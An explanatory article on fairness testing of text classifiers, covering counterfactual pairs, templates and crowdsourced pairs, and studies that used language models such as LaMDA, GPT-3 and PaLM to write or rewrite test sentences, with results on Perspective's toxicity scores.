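# Using large language models to write test inputs for fairness testing

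## How text classifiers are tested for unfair treatment

Fairness testing means running software on chosen inputs to find out whether it treats people differently because of traits such as sex, race or religion. For software that reads text, the inputs are usually sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, and the tester looks for changes in the output. Researchers and paid online workers used to write these sentences. Since about 2022, some researchers have instead used large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue or rewrite text a user gives them. Language models also learn stereotypes from their training text, so they may have the same biases that the test is supposed to find.

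The software under test is usually a text classifier, which reads a passage and returns a label, a score or both. Sentiment classifiers sort text into positive, negative and neutral, and companies run them on product reviews and customer feedback. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) also lists hiring platforms and mental health diagnostics among the uses. Toxicity classifiers estimate how likely a comment is to be rude or abusive. A website might delete comments that score above a threshold or send them to a moderator.

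### How group names pick up bad labels

A text classifier can learn an unintended bias against a group from the human-labelled examples used to train it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one case at Jigsaw, a Google unit. Jigsaw trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

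The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. "Homosexual" (0.8% against 0.2%) and "Muslim" (0.2% against 0.1%) were also more common in toxic comments. The classifier was trained on too few harmless uses of these words to distinguish them from toxic ones, so it treated the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, picked because they contained the affected words, and trained the classifier again. A measure of how unevenly false alarms were spread across identity terms (words that name a social group) dropped from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly picked passages instead raised the measure slightly, to 77.72. Overall performance hardly changed in either case. The imbalance in the data was therefore a cause of the bias, but correcting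 it left much of the bias in place.

Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, Perspective, was repaired in a similar way. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared its first version with a later one and found that the later one had less bias around identity terms, but still some. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports what may be further evidence of this bias. Among texts that a language model had written and Perspective had scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all the texts. The gap only suggests bias, because some of those texts really were abusive. One of the researchers read 50 of them and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

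### Counterfactual pairs

Controlled sentences take away most of that doubt. A tester writes a sentence x, then a second sentence x′ that is meant to differ from it only in the social group it refers to. Together they form a counterfactual pair. The tester runs both through the model under test, meaning the classifier whose fairness is in question, and compares the results. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2022), in *ASTRAEA*, write the requirement as an inequality. With s for the score and τ (tau) for the largest gap the tester will tolerate, the model passes if

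|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ τ

and fails if the gap is larger. For a model that returns labels, the pair fails if the two labels differ.

Take a toxicity classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 and applies the label "toxic" from 0.5 upwards, and set τ at 0.2. The scores here are invented:

- "My Muslim neighbour complained about the noise again." Score: 0.44
- "My Christian neighbour complained about the noise again." Score: 0.13

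The gap is 0.31, so the pair fails the score check, but it passes the label check because both sentences are labeled non-toxic. Scores of 0.52 and 0.47 would reverse both results, since the gap would be tiny but the labels would differ. Which check matters depends on what the website does with the output. Dixon and colleagues point out that skewed scores can silence people where a site deletes high-scoring comments, and can get their comments published sooner where moderators review those comments first.

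The failure rate is the share of pairs that fail, so 30 failures in 200 pairs is a rate of 15%. It depends heavily on the threshold τ. Soremekun and colleagues gave four language models sentences with a blank, such as "The doctor took a plane to ___ hometown", and measured how much the probabilities of "his" and "her" shifted when the occupation changed. For the same models, 56% of the test cases failed with τ at 0.05 and 12% failed with τ at 0.3, so a failure rate means little without its threshold.

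### Testing without a correct answer

Most software tests compare an output with a known right answer, but a text classifier's score often has no such answer. For example, nobody can say whether the sentence about the Christian neighbour should score 0.13 or 0.2. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for each input. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the software on both, and checks a property that must hold if the software works properly. In the paper's example, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change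 the sentiment label. If it does, at least one of the two labels is wrong.

In a fairness test, the transformation is the change of group, and the property is that the output stays the same or changes by no more than τ. Soremekun and colleagues found a violation in Google's commercial sentiment service, which scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" at 0.6. Any reader can see that the second score is wrong, but the test flags the pair just by comparing the scores, so a computer can check hundreds of thousands of pairs.

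A useless classifier that gave every sentence the same score would pass every pair, so the test cannot replace a check of accuracy. The test also assumes that both sentences in a pair deserve the same output. If they differ in something besides the group, the pair is invalid and a failure is not reliable evidence of bias.

The phrase "differ only in the group" can be read in two ways. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), distinguishes causal fairness, which changes the sensitive trait and leaves everything else alone, from strict counterfactual fairness, which also changes whatever the trait would have brought about. Suppose a sentence has a Muslim man walking to the mosque on Friday, and a tester changes him to a Christian. Under the first definition he still walks to the mosque, but under the second he might walk to a church. Despite their name,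 counterfactual pairs mostly follow the first definition.

### Templates, grammars and crowdworkers

The oldest way to produce test sentences in bulk is to fill in templates, which are fixed sentences with slots. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven templates. Seven have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, as in "[person] made me feel [emotion]". With 60 ways to name a person and 20 emotion words, each of these yields 1,200 sentences. The other four are neutral, as in "I saw [person] in the market", and yield 60 sentences each. Together, the templates produce the 8,640 sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The sentences refer to people by phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son", or by first names common among African Americans or European Americans.

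Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test 219 systems from a 2018 competition. Entrants learned the purpose of the extra sentences only afterwards. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems consistently scored one gender higher than the other. Differences by race were even more common, and most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with African American names. The average differences were small, under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the largest reached 0.34. A consistent difference of 0.03 would fall below most pairwise thresholds, but the researchers detected it with a significance test, which for gender covered 1,584 comparisons per system.

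Templates give the tester nearly complete control over what changes within a pair, but they limit the range of inputs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad deliberately kept their sentences short and grammatically simple, and the corpus covers only two genders and two races, a limit that *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) also notes. Few people write only in sentences like "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking." Kardkovács and colleagues also mention evidence that rewording a template without changing its meaning can change the measured bias.

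A grammar extends the idea of a template. The tester writes rules for assembling sentences rather than writing whole sentences. For example, one rule may say that a sentence consists of a subject, a verb and an object, and another that a subject is an occupation or a name. The final rules list the words to use. ASTRAEA, a system by Soremekun and colleagues, works this way. A graduate student wrote its first grammar in 30 to 45 minutes, and that grammar can produce about 139,500 sentences.

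ASTRAEA first builds test sentences by combining words at random, then favours the words that caused failures in the first round. Across 18 language-processing systems, about 13% of the random test cases failed, compared with about 23% in the second round. This helps developers find faults, but it also means that a failure rate depends on the choice of sentences as much as on the model. Neither figure measures how often these systems would fail on ordinary text.

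ASTRAEA's sentences are still somewhat stiff. When 205 people rated how sensible a sample of sentences was on a scale from 1 to 10, ASTRAEA's averaged 6.3 and human-written ones averaged 7.8. Another limitation is that a grammar can expose a bias only if someone thought to include the words that trigger it.

Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, can provide more varied test sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked workers in the United States to write a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then change as few words as possible to make it describe an advantaged group. Five other workers checked each pair, and 1,508 of the 2,000 pairs passed. These covered nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and religion. *CrowS-Pairs* tests language models rather than classifiers, measuring which sentence in each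 pair a model finds more probable. But its pairs have the same format as counterfactual pairs and can go wrong in the same ways.

It went wrong a lot. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined a random sample of 100 of these pairs and found only 3% free of the flaws on their list. Setting aside basic slips such as typos raised the figure to just 7%. Some examples:

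- One pair compares a Scottish horse with an American horse, where no social group is at stake.
- Another sets "He is Asian and nerdy" against "She is white and outgoing", which changes the gender and the personality along with the race.
- In a third, Vince is "poor" or "rich", "so he had very little money", and the second version contradicts itself.
- Some pairs swap first names, such as Julius and Tom, and assume that every reader will infer the intended race.

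The second of these flaws would ruin a test of a classifier, though others would do less harm. A sentiment classifier can reasonably score "nerdy" and "outgoing" differently, so failing such a test is not evidence of bias. Winogender, a much smaller set that researchers wrote for a different task, did far better, with 58% of its tests free of flaws. Blodgett and colleagues still see value in crowdsourcing because workers produce a wider range of text and stereotypes than templates or researchers do. Testers using these methods could get control or variety but had trouble getting both.

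### Asking a language model for sentences

Soremekun and colleagues considered using language models to write fairness tests but argued against it. They reasoned that a model such as GPT-2, from 2019, would need a large dataset for further training, and then more data and training for each new trait, while a grammar needed one more rule per trait.

Few-shot prompting removed much of that objection. The user puts a handful of worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any retraining. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made the technique widely known. An invented prompt for a fairness test might look like this:

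> Write one sentence about the person that involves the activity.
>
> Person: old man. Activity: repairing bicycles.
> Sentence: The old man next door has been repairing bicycles since he retired.
>
> Person: deaf student. Activity: debating.
> Sentence: Our team won because the deaf student was so good at debating.
>
> Person: Muslim woman. Activity: investing.
> Sentence:

The language model, here called the generator, fills in the last line of the prompt, perhaps with "The Muslim woman on our board has a gift for investing in small firms." In this example, "Muslim woman" is the identity term and "investing" is the concept term, meaning the trait, job or activity that the sentence links to the group. A second prompt can ask for the same sentence about a Christian woman to complete the pair, and a third can ask for a paraphrase of both.

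Researchers hoped that language models would make test sentences cheaper to produce. Kardkovács and colleagues observe that natural, varied sentences covering many kinds of bias had required domain experts or crowdworkers, who are expensive. Researchers also wanted sentences closer to what people write, with more variety in wording and structure than filling slots in a template allows. Zheng and colleagues expect similar gains for metamorphic testing in general, where the work of writing good transformations has long held the method back. A tester can also add a group that no template covers, or a bias that nobody has tested for yet, just by changing a line of the prompt.

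## Rewriting real comments: Google's 2022 test of a toxicity classifier

A language model can also edit text that people have written, so the test inputs stay close to what a classifier processes in use. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) at Google took online comments that mention a social group, had a language model rewrite each one without mentioning the group, and compared the toxicity scores that Perspective gave the two versions.

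The comments came from Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million English-language comments from 2015 to 2017. Crowdworkers had rated the comments for toxicity and had marked which social groups about 450,000 of them mentioned. Fryer and colleagues chose comments of 10 to 45 words about Muslims, Jews, transgender people, or gay, lesbian, bisexual and queer people (LGBQ+). They used a comment only if at least 80% of the crowdworkers who rated it agreed that it mentioned the group and at most 10% called it toxic.

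Many toxic comments are toxic only because they contain a slur, and a rewrite that removes the slur should get a lower score, so Fryer and colleagues left toxic comments out. The test can therefore find only false alarms, not abuse that Perspective misses.

A good rewrite had to keep the comment's meaning and correct label while removing every reference to the group, including indirect ones. One commenter argued that headscarves are a cultural choice, because some Muslim women don't wear them. The generator changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man, so the argument still made sense. As a safety precaution, Fryer and colleagues asked the generator only to remove groups, never to add them.

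### The prompt

The prompt consists of seven fixed examples of rewriting, the comment to rewrite, and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". To test a different group, the tester changes only the instruction. None of the seven examples removes a social group. They show other kinds of changes, such as making a sentence about a doctor scarier, making "next to the path" about France, and including the word "snow" in a phrase about a tree.

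The examples come from *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). Few-shot prompts usually contain examples of the exact task the model has to do. Reif and colleagues wanted one prompt that would work for any rewriting request, so they included examples of several kinds of request and relied on the model to apply them to a new one. They call this augmented zero-shot learning because the prompt contains examples, but none of the task itself.

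The examples mainly teach the model what an answer looks like. When Reif and colleagues gave Google's dialogue model LaMDA an instruction with no examples, it failed to return a valid rewrite 25.4% of the time. For instance, when asked to make a remark about an ugly dress more positive, it might compliment the user on their writing. With the mixed examples, the failure rate fell to 0.6%.

Fryer and colleagues also tried examples of their own task, and these worked no better. In one trial, all seven examples were about transgender people, and the last two mentioned beauty pageants and Laurel Hubbard, a weightlifter from New Zealand. The generator wrote up to 16 rewrites for each of 100 comments, and the unfiltered results included 31 references to weightlifters, 22 to New Zealand and 5 to beauty pageants. With the mixed examples, none of these subjects came up, and there were only 7 references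 to the bells, snow and trees in the last two of those examples. A tester who writes examples close to the target can therefore end up with a test set that repeats details from those examples.

### Choosing one rewrite out of sixteen

The generator was a version of LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model. It wrote up to 16 rewrites per comment, with enough randomness that they differed. A program discarded obvious failures, such as copies of the comment, pieces of the prompt and a shrug emoticon. The remaining rewrites had to pass three checks:

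- **Wording.** BLEU, a measure first used for machine translation, counts how many short runs of words two texts share. The rewrite had to score above 0.5 against the original.
- **Meaning.** BERTScore uses a language model, BERT, to match words by meaning. It penalises both missing content and added content. The threshold was again 0.5.
- **Leftover references.** A small classifier estimated whether the rewrite still mentioned the group, with 0.5 as the cut-off.

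The program ranked the remaining candidates by the average of their BLEU and BERTScore and sent only the top one to human raters. If no candidates remained, it started again, up to five times.

This ranking probably worked against the purpose of the test. A rewrite that fails to remove the reference to the group often stays closest to the original, so it will rank first unless the small classifier catches it.

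The raters then judged whether the rewrite was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group, whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original, and how close the two were in meaning on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating guidelines illustrate the scale with a commenter's question about how the reader would feel if a meeting began with a Muslim prayer to Allah.

| Score | Example of a rewrite |
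|---|---|
| 4 | Opening a meeting with a prayer |
| 3 | Opening a meeting with a Christian prayer to God |
| 2 | Opening a meeting with a brief political statement |
| 1 | "What's all this about meetings and prayers?" |
| 0 | "By the banks of the Seine." |

A rewrite counted as good if it was fluent, did not refer to the group, deserved the same label and scored at least 2 for meaning. The cut-off for meaning is loose, since a political statement differs from a prayer. Fryer and colleagues chose it to allow varied rewrites, and they suggest a stricter one for using the pairs to repair a classifier.

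Three of the researchers rated the rewrites without seeing which method had produced each one. At least two of them rated each rewrite, and the third settled disagreements. All three were white citizens of Western countries, and they acknowledge that this could have affected what they saw as toxic or as a neutral replacement.

### Four methods on comments about Islam

Fryer and colleagues compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 comments about Islam. One method, deletion, removed every word on a list of 15, such as "Muslim", "mosque" and "hijab". Another, word substitution, replaced such words with Christian ones, for example "mosque" with "church" and "sharia" with "canon law".

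The third was *Polyjuice*, a general-purpose generator of altered sentences that Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) made by training GPT-2 further on pairs of sentences. A user can choose the kind of change and blank out the words to replace. Fryer and colleagues used it to produce 16 candidates per comment, generating half of them by blanking out the identity terms, and applied the same filters as for LaMDA.

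| Method | Rewrites rated | Fluent | Group removed | Good overall | Average change in Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | −0.15 |
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | Too few good rewrites |

The percentages leave out comments for which a method produced nothing usable. Out of all 200 comments, LaMDA produced about 119 good rewrites and Polyjuice about 17, compared with 169 for substitution and 66 for deletion.

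The simple word list therefore performed best by a wide margin. Deletion failed mostly because it produced ungrammatical text. For example, one commenter was shocked that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and deleting those words left three pairs of empty quotation marks. Polyjuice usually failed to remove the reference to the group. In the same comment, it kept "islam" and "islamic" and changed "Muslim" to "islandic". However, Polyjuice was not designed for fairness tests, and Fryer and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use it for one.

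LaMDA's rewrites were as fluent as those from substitution, but more of them still referred to Islam. LaMDA's rewrites were also more varied. Nearly all of substitution's good rewrites scored 3 for meaning, because the method swaps one religion for another. Of LaMDA's rewrites, 14.1% were good and scored 4, about 25% were good and scored 3, and about 23% were good and scored 2. Requiring a score of at least 3 lowers LaMDA's share of good rewrites from 62.3% to 39.3% but barely changes substitution's.

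Some of the looser rewrites are clever. For example, one commenter wrote that some people are born transgender and asked why this was a question of "left" or "right", and LaMDA changed "transgender" to "left-handed". Such a rewrite changes the subject as well as the group, which adds variety but gives the tester less control over what the pair measures.

### Why "cisgender athletes" still refers to transgender people

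Substitution did much worse on the other three groups, and its lead over LaMDA disappeared. Fryer and colleagues rated between 94 and 99 LaMDA rewrites for each group, but only 20 substitutions, so the substitution figures are rough.

| Group | Good rewrites, LaMDA | Good rewrites, substitution | Score change, LaMDA | Score change, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 58.5% | 80% | −0.15 | −0.05 |
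| Judaism | 50.5% | 50% | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| LGBQ+ | 48.5% | 50% | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Transgender | 36.4% | 35% | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The word list replaced "transgender" with "cisgender", which means not transgender. But people rarely use that label. They usually just write "athletes", not "cisgender athletes". A comment about "cisgender athletes" is still recognisably part of an argument about transgender athletes, so the swap doesn't remove the reference to transgender people. "Same-sex marriage" has the same problem, since people usually call opposite-sex marriage just "marriage".

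A longer word list would not solve this, because the natural edit is often to delete the word rather than replace it. Deleting "transgender" works in "transgender athletes" but not in "Some people are born transgender." The right edit depends on the rest of the sentence, which a language model can in principle take into account.

Raters found that only 43.9% of LaMDA's rewrites of these comments were free of references to transgender people, about the same as substitution's 42.1%. Much of the problem was in choosing among the 16 candidates. Across the four groups, raters rejected 200 of LaMDA's top-ranked rewrites. One of the researchers then looked through the lower-ranked candidates and found a plausible rewrite in 105 of those cases. Counting these would have raised the overall success rate to 75%. That figure is optimistic because one person chose the rewrites with the other candidates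 in view, but it suggests that better selection alone would have helped a lot.

### Whether a larger drop means a better test

All three methods that produced enough good rewrites lowered Perspective's average toxicity score, so the classifier tended to rate harmless comments as more toxic when they mentioned Islam. The drop was about twice as large for LaMDA (0.15) as for substitution (0.08). Fryer and colleagues suggest that LaMDA's rewrites may be the harder test.

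Fryer and colleagues conjecture that this is because substitution never leaves the subject of religion. If Perspective treats any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity, the Muslim and Christian versions will both score too high, and the gap between them will be small. The results by group fit this idea. For the two religions, substitution lowered the score by an average of only 0.04 and 0.05, while LaMDA lowered it by 0.11 and 0.15. For the other two groups, substitution lowered it slightly more than LaMDA did. But each substitution average comes from just 7 to 16 pairs.

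If it is right, the two methods measure different things. Substitution shows whether Perspective scores comments about Muslims as more toxic than the same comments about Christians, while removing the group shows whether mentioning Muslims raises the score at all. A tester may want to know both, and the larger number from removal is not a reason to prefer that method.

LaMDA also changed more of the text, which could have lowered the score for other reasons. One commenter questioned a man's loyalty and asked whether the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia or Qatar was influencing him. LaMDA replaced these with the Democrats, the Republicans and the Supreme Court. The original hints at foreign control, while the rewrite sounds like an ordinary political complaint. A moderator might not find either toxic enough to delete, so the pair can pass the question about labels. But a reader could reasonably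 find the original more hostile, in which case a lower score for the rewrite would not be a mistake.

The results for deletion suggest that bigger edits are not the whole explanation. Every good rewrite by deletion got the top score for meaning, which means it changed nothing beyond what was needed to remove the group, yet deletion produced the largest average drop in the classifier's score. However, each method's average covers a different set of comments, and deletion succeeded mainly on easy ones, where the identity term was an adjective that could simply be removed. About 50 comments should have had good rewrites from all three methods. Comparing the scores on those alone would have been fairer, but Fryer and colleagues do not report that comparison.

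A more direct check is to measure how much the score moves when the wording changes but the group does not. Yang, Levy and colleagues did this for language models that answer questions in *Compared to What?* (2026). When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap may not be due to gender.

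Yang and colleagues also found that larger edits change a model's answers more often. They had a language model paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the text, and asked a small Llama model whether the patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% for the lightest paraphrases to 14% for the heaviest. They therefore recommend comparing each group swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text.

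Fryer and colleagues did not include this control, which would have meant asking LaMDA to reword each comment while keeping the reference to Muslims. If those rewordings had lowered the score by 0.05 on average, only about 0.10 of the 0.15 drop could have been due to removing the reference.

Random noise would raise some scores and lower others, so it could not easily produce an average drop, but a consistent tendency in the generator could. Reif and colleagues noticed that LaMDA's rewrites became more formal even when they asked only for a paraphrase, and more formal wording might well get a lower toxicity score. Nobody has measured how large this effect was for Perspective, and it can't be inferred from what Yang and colleagues found about question-answering models.

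Yang and colleagues still found some bias after controlling for the effect of paraphrasing. When they swapped the gender in professional biographies, the model Qwen3-32B shifted measurably away from "professor" and towards "nurse" for the female versions. This shift was larger than any that paraphrasing produced.

Together, the scores are fairly good evidence that Perspective rated harmless comments as more toxic because they mentioned these groups, especially as deletion, which changed the comments least, gave the same result. They are weak evidence that a language model writes better tests than a word list.

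### Asking crowdworkers which pairs deserve the same label

Fryer and colleagues judged for themselves which pairs deserved the same label. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Dorner, Peychev and colleagues asked crowdworkers instead.

The question matters because changing the group mentioned in a comment can rightly change its label. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and says they arise when a swap turns a sentence into a stereotype or an attack on a vulnerable group. In an example from Dorner and colleagues, a commenter dislikes a film because it is "so old", and the altered version says "so gay". A classifier that gives only the second version a high toxicity score is working properly, but a fairness test would count the difference as a failure.

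Dorner and colleagues also started from Civil Comments and altered the comments in three ways. The first was word replacement. The second was a system trained to mask the words that signal a group and fill the gaps with words for another group. The third was GPT-3, which was given no examples, only instructions such as "Please rewrite the following sentence to be about" one group rather than another. For most of the pairs, a classifier checked that the group had changed. The three methods produced 100,000 pairs, including 15,000 from GPT-3.

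They then showed each of 720 pairs, 240 from each method, to nine crowdworkers. Each pair swapped men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people. The main question was whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. Workers could answer that both comments deserved the same treatment, that deleting one would be easier to justify, or that it would be acceptable to delete either one and keep the other.

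| Method | Unfair to treat differently, all votes | Unfair to treat differently, majority of nine | Content otherwise preserved, majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Trained rewriting system | 85.2% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 87.9% |

GPT-3's pairs were slightly less likely to be valid than those from plain word replacement, much as LaMDA had done worse than word replacement on comments about Islam. But word replacement did worse on factual accuracy, for example by turning the "white house" into the "black house" and calling Obama white.

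The majority figures also leave out a lot of disagreement. About one vote in six on GPT-3's pairs went against equal treatment, even though the majority favoured it for almost 94% of the pairs.

Agreement was lower on a more mixed sample. Dorner and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random from the whole pool and asked five workers per pair whether the average American would think the two comments deserved equal treatment. The majority said yes for 78.8% of the pairs, as did 70.9% of the individual votes. One likely reason is that the pool also contained swaps between different kinds of group. In one pair, "You boys don't go fishing" became "You Hindus don't go fishing", which can sound like mockery. A tester who used all 500 pairs without checking them would include 106 for which most workers did not say yes.

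Checking every pair by hand is expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,490 human judgements to find the invalid ones. At its ordinary setting, it caught only 28.6% of the pairs that people had rejected. A setting that flagged pairs much more readily caught 46.6%, but also removed about 13% of the valid pairs.

Another experiment by Dorner and colleagues gives a better reason to use varied rewrites than the score changes Fryer and colleagues reported. They trained toxicity classifiers to give both comments in a pair the same output. A classifier trained on swaps of 50 common identity terms gave matching labels for 98.3% of new pairs made the same way. It did so for only 86.3% of pairs from the trained rewriting system, so a developer who tested only with word swaps would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

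### Who decides that a pair is valid

Whether two texts should count as equivalent depends on the classifier's purpose. Dorner and colleagues point out that two biographies that differ only in gender should count as equivalent in a professional setting but not in online dating, so they asked about deleting comments rather than about similarity in general.

It also depends on who votes and how a tester combines the votes. Dorner and colleagues took 500 pairs that a single worker had accepted but their classifier was unsure about, and asked two more workers. For 47% of these pairs, both new workers disagreed with the first. One person's opinion on a hard case is therefore weak evidence, which is also a reason for caution about a test whose three raters belonged to the team that designed it.

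With more raters, a tester still has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Dorner and colleagues used a majority vote, but they note that a tester could instead require equal treatment whenever at least one person asks for it. That would include more pairs and protect people whose view of what is insulting differs from the majority's, but it would also bring back many pairs that most raters consider unreasonable.

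Dorner and colleagues also shaped the vote by screening the workers, who had to pass a test on pairs with a "relatively obvious" answer. Similar pairs later served as attention checks. To choose the pairs for the entry test, they tried them on ten other workers and kept only those on which at least eight gave the intended answer. This is a sensible way to keep out careless workers, but it may also have removed some careful ones with unusual views.

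Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels directly in high-stakes applications. The workers who provided the labels were mostly in the United States, and were neither experts in discrimination law nor people with a direct stake in the outcome. The researchers recommend collecting new judgements from experts and affected people for each application, and repeating this as language changes. Collecting these judgements still costs money, even though a language model can generate thousands of pairs cheaply.

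### The end of Perspective, and newer generators

Perspective will remain in service until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the 2022 test on the same classifier. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February and will not help users move to another tool.

Even before that, it was doubtful that anyone could repeat the test exactly, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers a way to keep using an old version. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on a widely used set of prompts. When other researchers rescored the prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Fryer and colleagues' figures thus describe Perspective as it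 was when they tested it.

Hartmann and colleagues also explain that the scores do not correspond to any real-world quantity. Jigsaw adjusted them to an artificial mixture of half toxic and half harmless text. An average drop of 0.15 is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it does not mean that 15 fewer readers in 100 would find a comment toxic.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores can help with comparisons on those texts, but the archive has none for new rewrites. The obvious replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and its developers warn of bias against vulnerable groups. OpenAI's moderation service, like Perspective, can change without the user knowing which version produced a score.

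No published study appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with a newer generator. The closest work, *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 to alter film reviews, news articles and other texts, but did not change the social groups mentioned in them.

Newer models can still need help writing proper pairs. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one language model writes paired prompts for testing others. When given its instructions in a single block, the model wrote separate prompts instead of pairs. It produced pairs only after the researchers divided the instructions into numbered steps and added a worked example.

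The closest successor to the 2022 test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM model swap one group for another and adjust the rest of the sentence to match. For example, a sentence about a Muslim friend who went to the mosque might become one about a Hindu friend who went to the temple. PaLM also wrote new requests of the kind people send to chatbots, with a slot for the group's name.

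Some of the pairs received very different scores. Sturman and colleagues had built a classifier that combines the outputs of three existing ones. It gave a hate score of 0.39 to a request for a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture, and 0.02 to the same request about Catholic culture. After they retrained it on data balanced across groups, the scores fell to 0.01 and 0.

A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected errors in the rewritten texts and flagged swaps that no longer made sense. One rewrite changed a request for a cool LGBTQ+ bar into a request for a cool "straight bar", which could sound like a wish to keep gay people out. After reviewing the flagged cases by hand, Sturman and colleagues removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts (less than 0.3%).

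The crowdworkers in Dorner and colleagues' study had rejected about 21% of a random sample. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the texts and generators differed and Gemini repaired some of the rewrites. But the people in the later study checked only the pairs Gemini had flagged, so any bad pair it missed stayed in the test.

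## Writing hate speech tests from examples and instructions: ToxiGen and GPT-HateCheck

A tester who has no comments to rewrite can have the generator write every message from scratch. Each message has an expected label, hateful or harmless, and the tester counts how often the model under test gets the label wrong for each group, rather than comparing its outputs on counterfactual pairs. The expected label comes from the prompt, so a message counts as harmless if the tester asked for a harmless one. This saves much of the labelling, but the results depend on how reliably the generator follows the prompt.

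ToxiGen prompts the generator with examples to imitate, while GPT-HateCheck mostly uses instructions that describe what to write.

### Continuing a list of statements

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) created *ToxiGen* by having GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 groups, including Muslims, Latinos, women and people with physical disabilities. Half of the prompts called for harmless statements and half for toxic ones. They wanted toxic statements without slurs or swearwords, because these are harder for classifiers to detect and for researchers to collect online. About 98% of the statements contain no such words.

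The even split is meant to counter the problem Dixon and colleagues found at Jigsaw, where a classifier treated group names as signs of toxicity. In one dataset from social media, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could do well on these just by flagging them all. If half of the statements about each group are harmless, a classifier that flags every mention is wrong half the time.

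For each group, Hartvigsen and colleagues built one set of harmless examples and one set of toxic ones, 26 sets in all. The harmless examples came from blog posts and news articles, and the toxic ones from Reddit and hate forums. Good examples were scarce, so the researchers gave GPT-3 the ones they had, read its responses, added the best to the set and repeated the process. The final sets had 20 to 50 sentences each, some of them written by GPT-3.

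To produce a statement, a program draws five sentences at random from one set and puts them in a hyphenated list, with a blank item at the end. GPT-3 continues the list, and the program stops it at the end of the line. One harmless prompt about Native Americans includes the line "indigenous people have lived in north america for more than 12,000 years". The program draws again for each statement so that no single example can dominate the results, although all the examples for a group still come from a few dozen sentences.

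ToxiGen generated about 5% of its statements with ALICE, a variant of its method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3's word choices toward text the classifier is likely to misclassify.

### How often the prompt's label is right

Hartvigsen and colleagues showed 792 of the statements to crowdworkers, with three workers judging each one. For 90.5% of the statements, at least two of the three thought a human had written the text. The workers also rated how harmful each statement was, and the researchers converted these ratings to "non-toxic", "ambiguous" or "toxic". All three workers agreed on the category for 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed for 93%.

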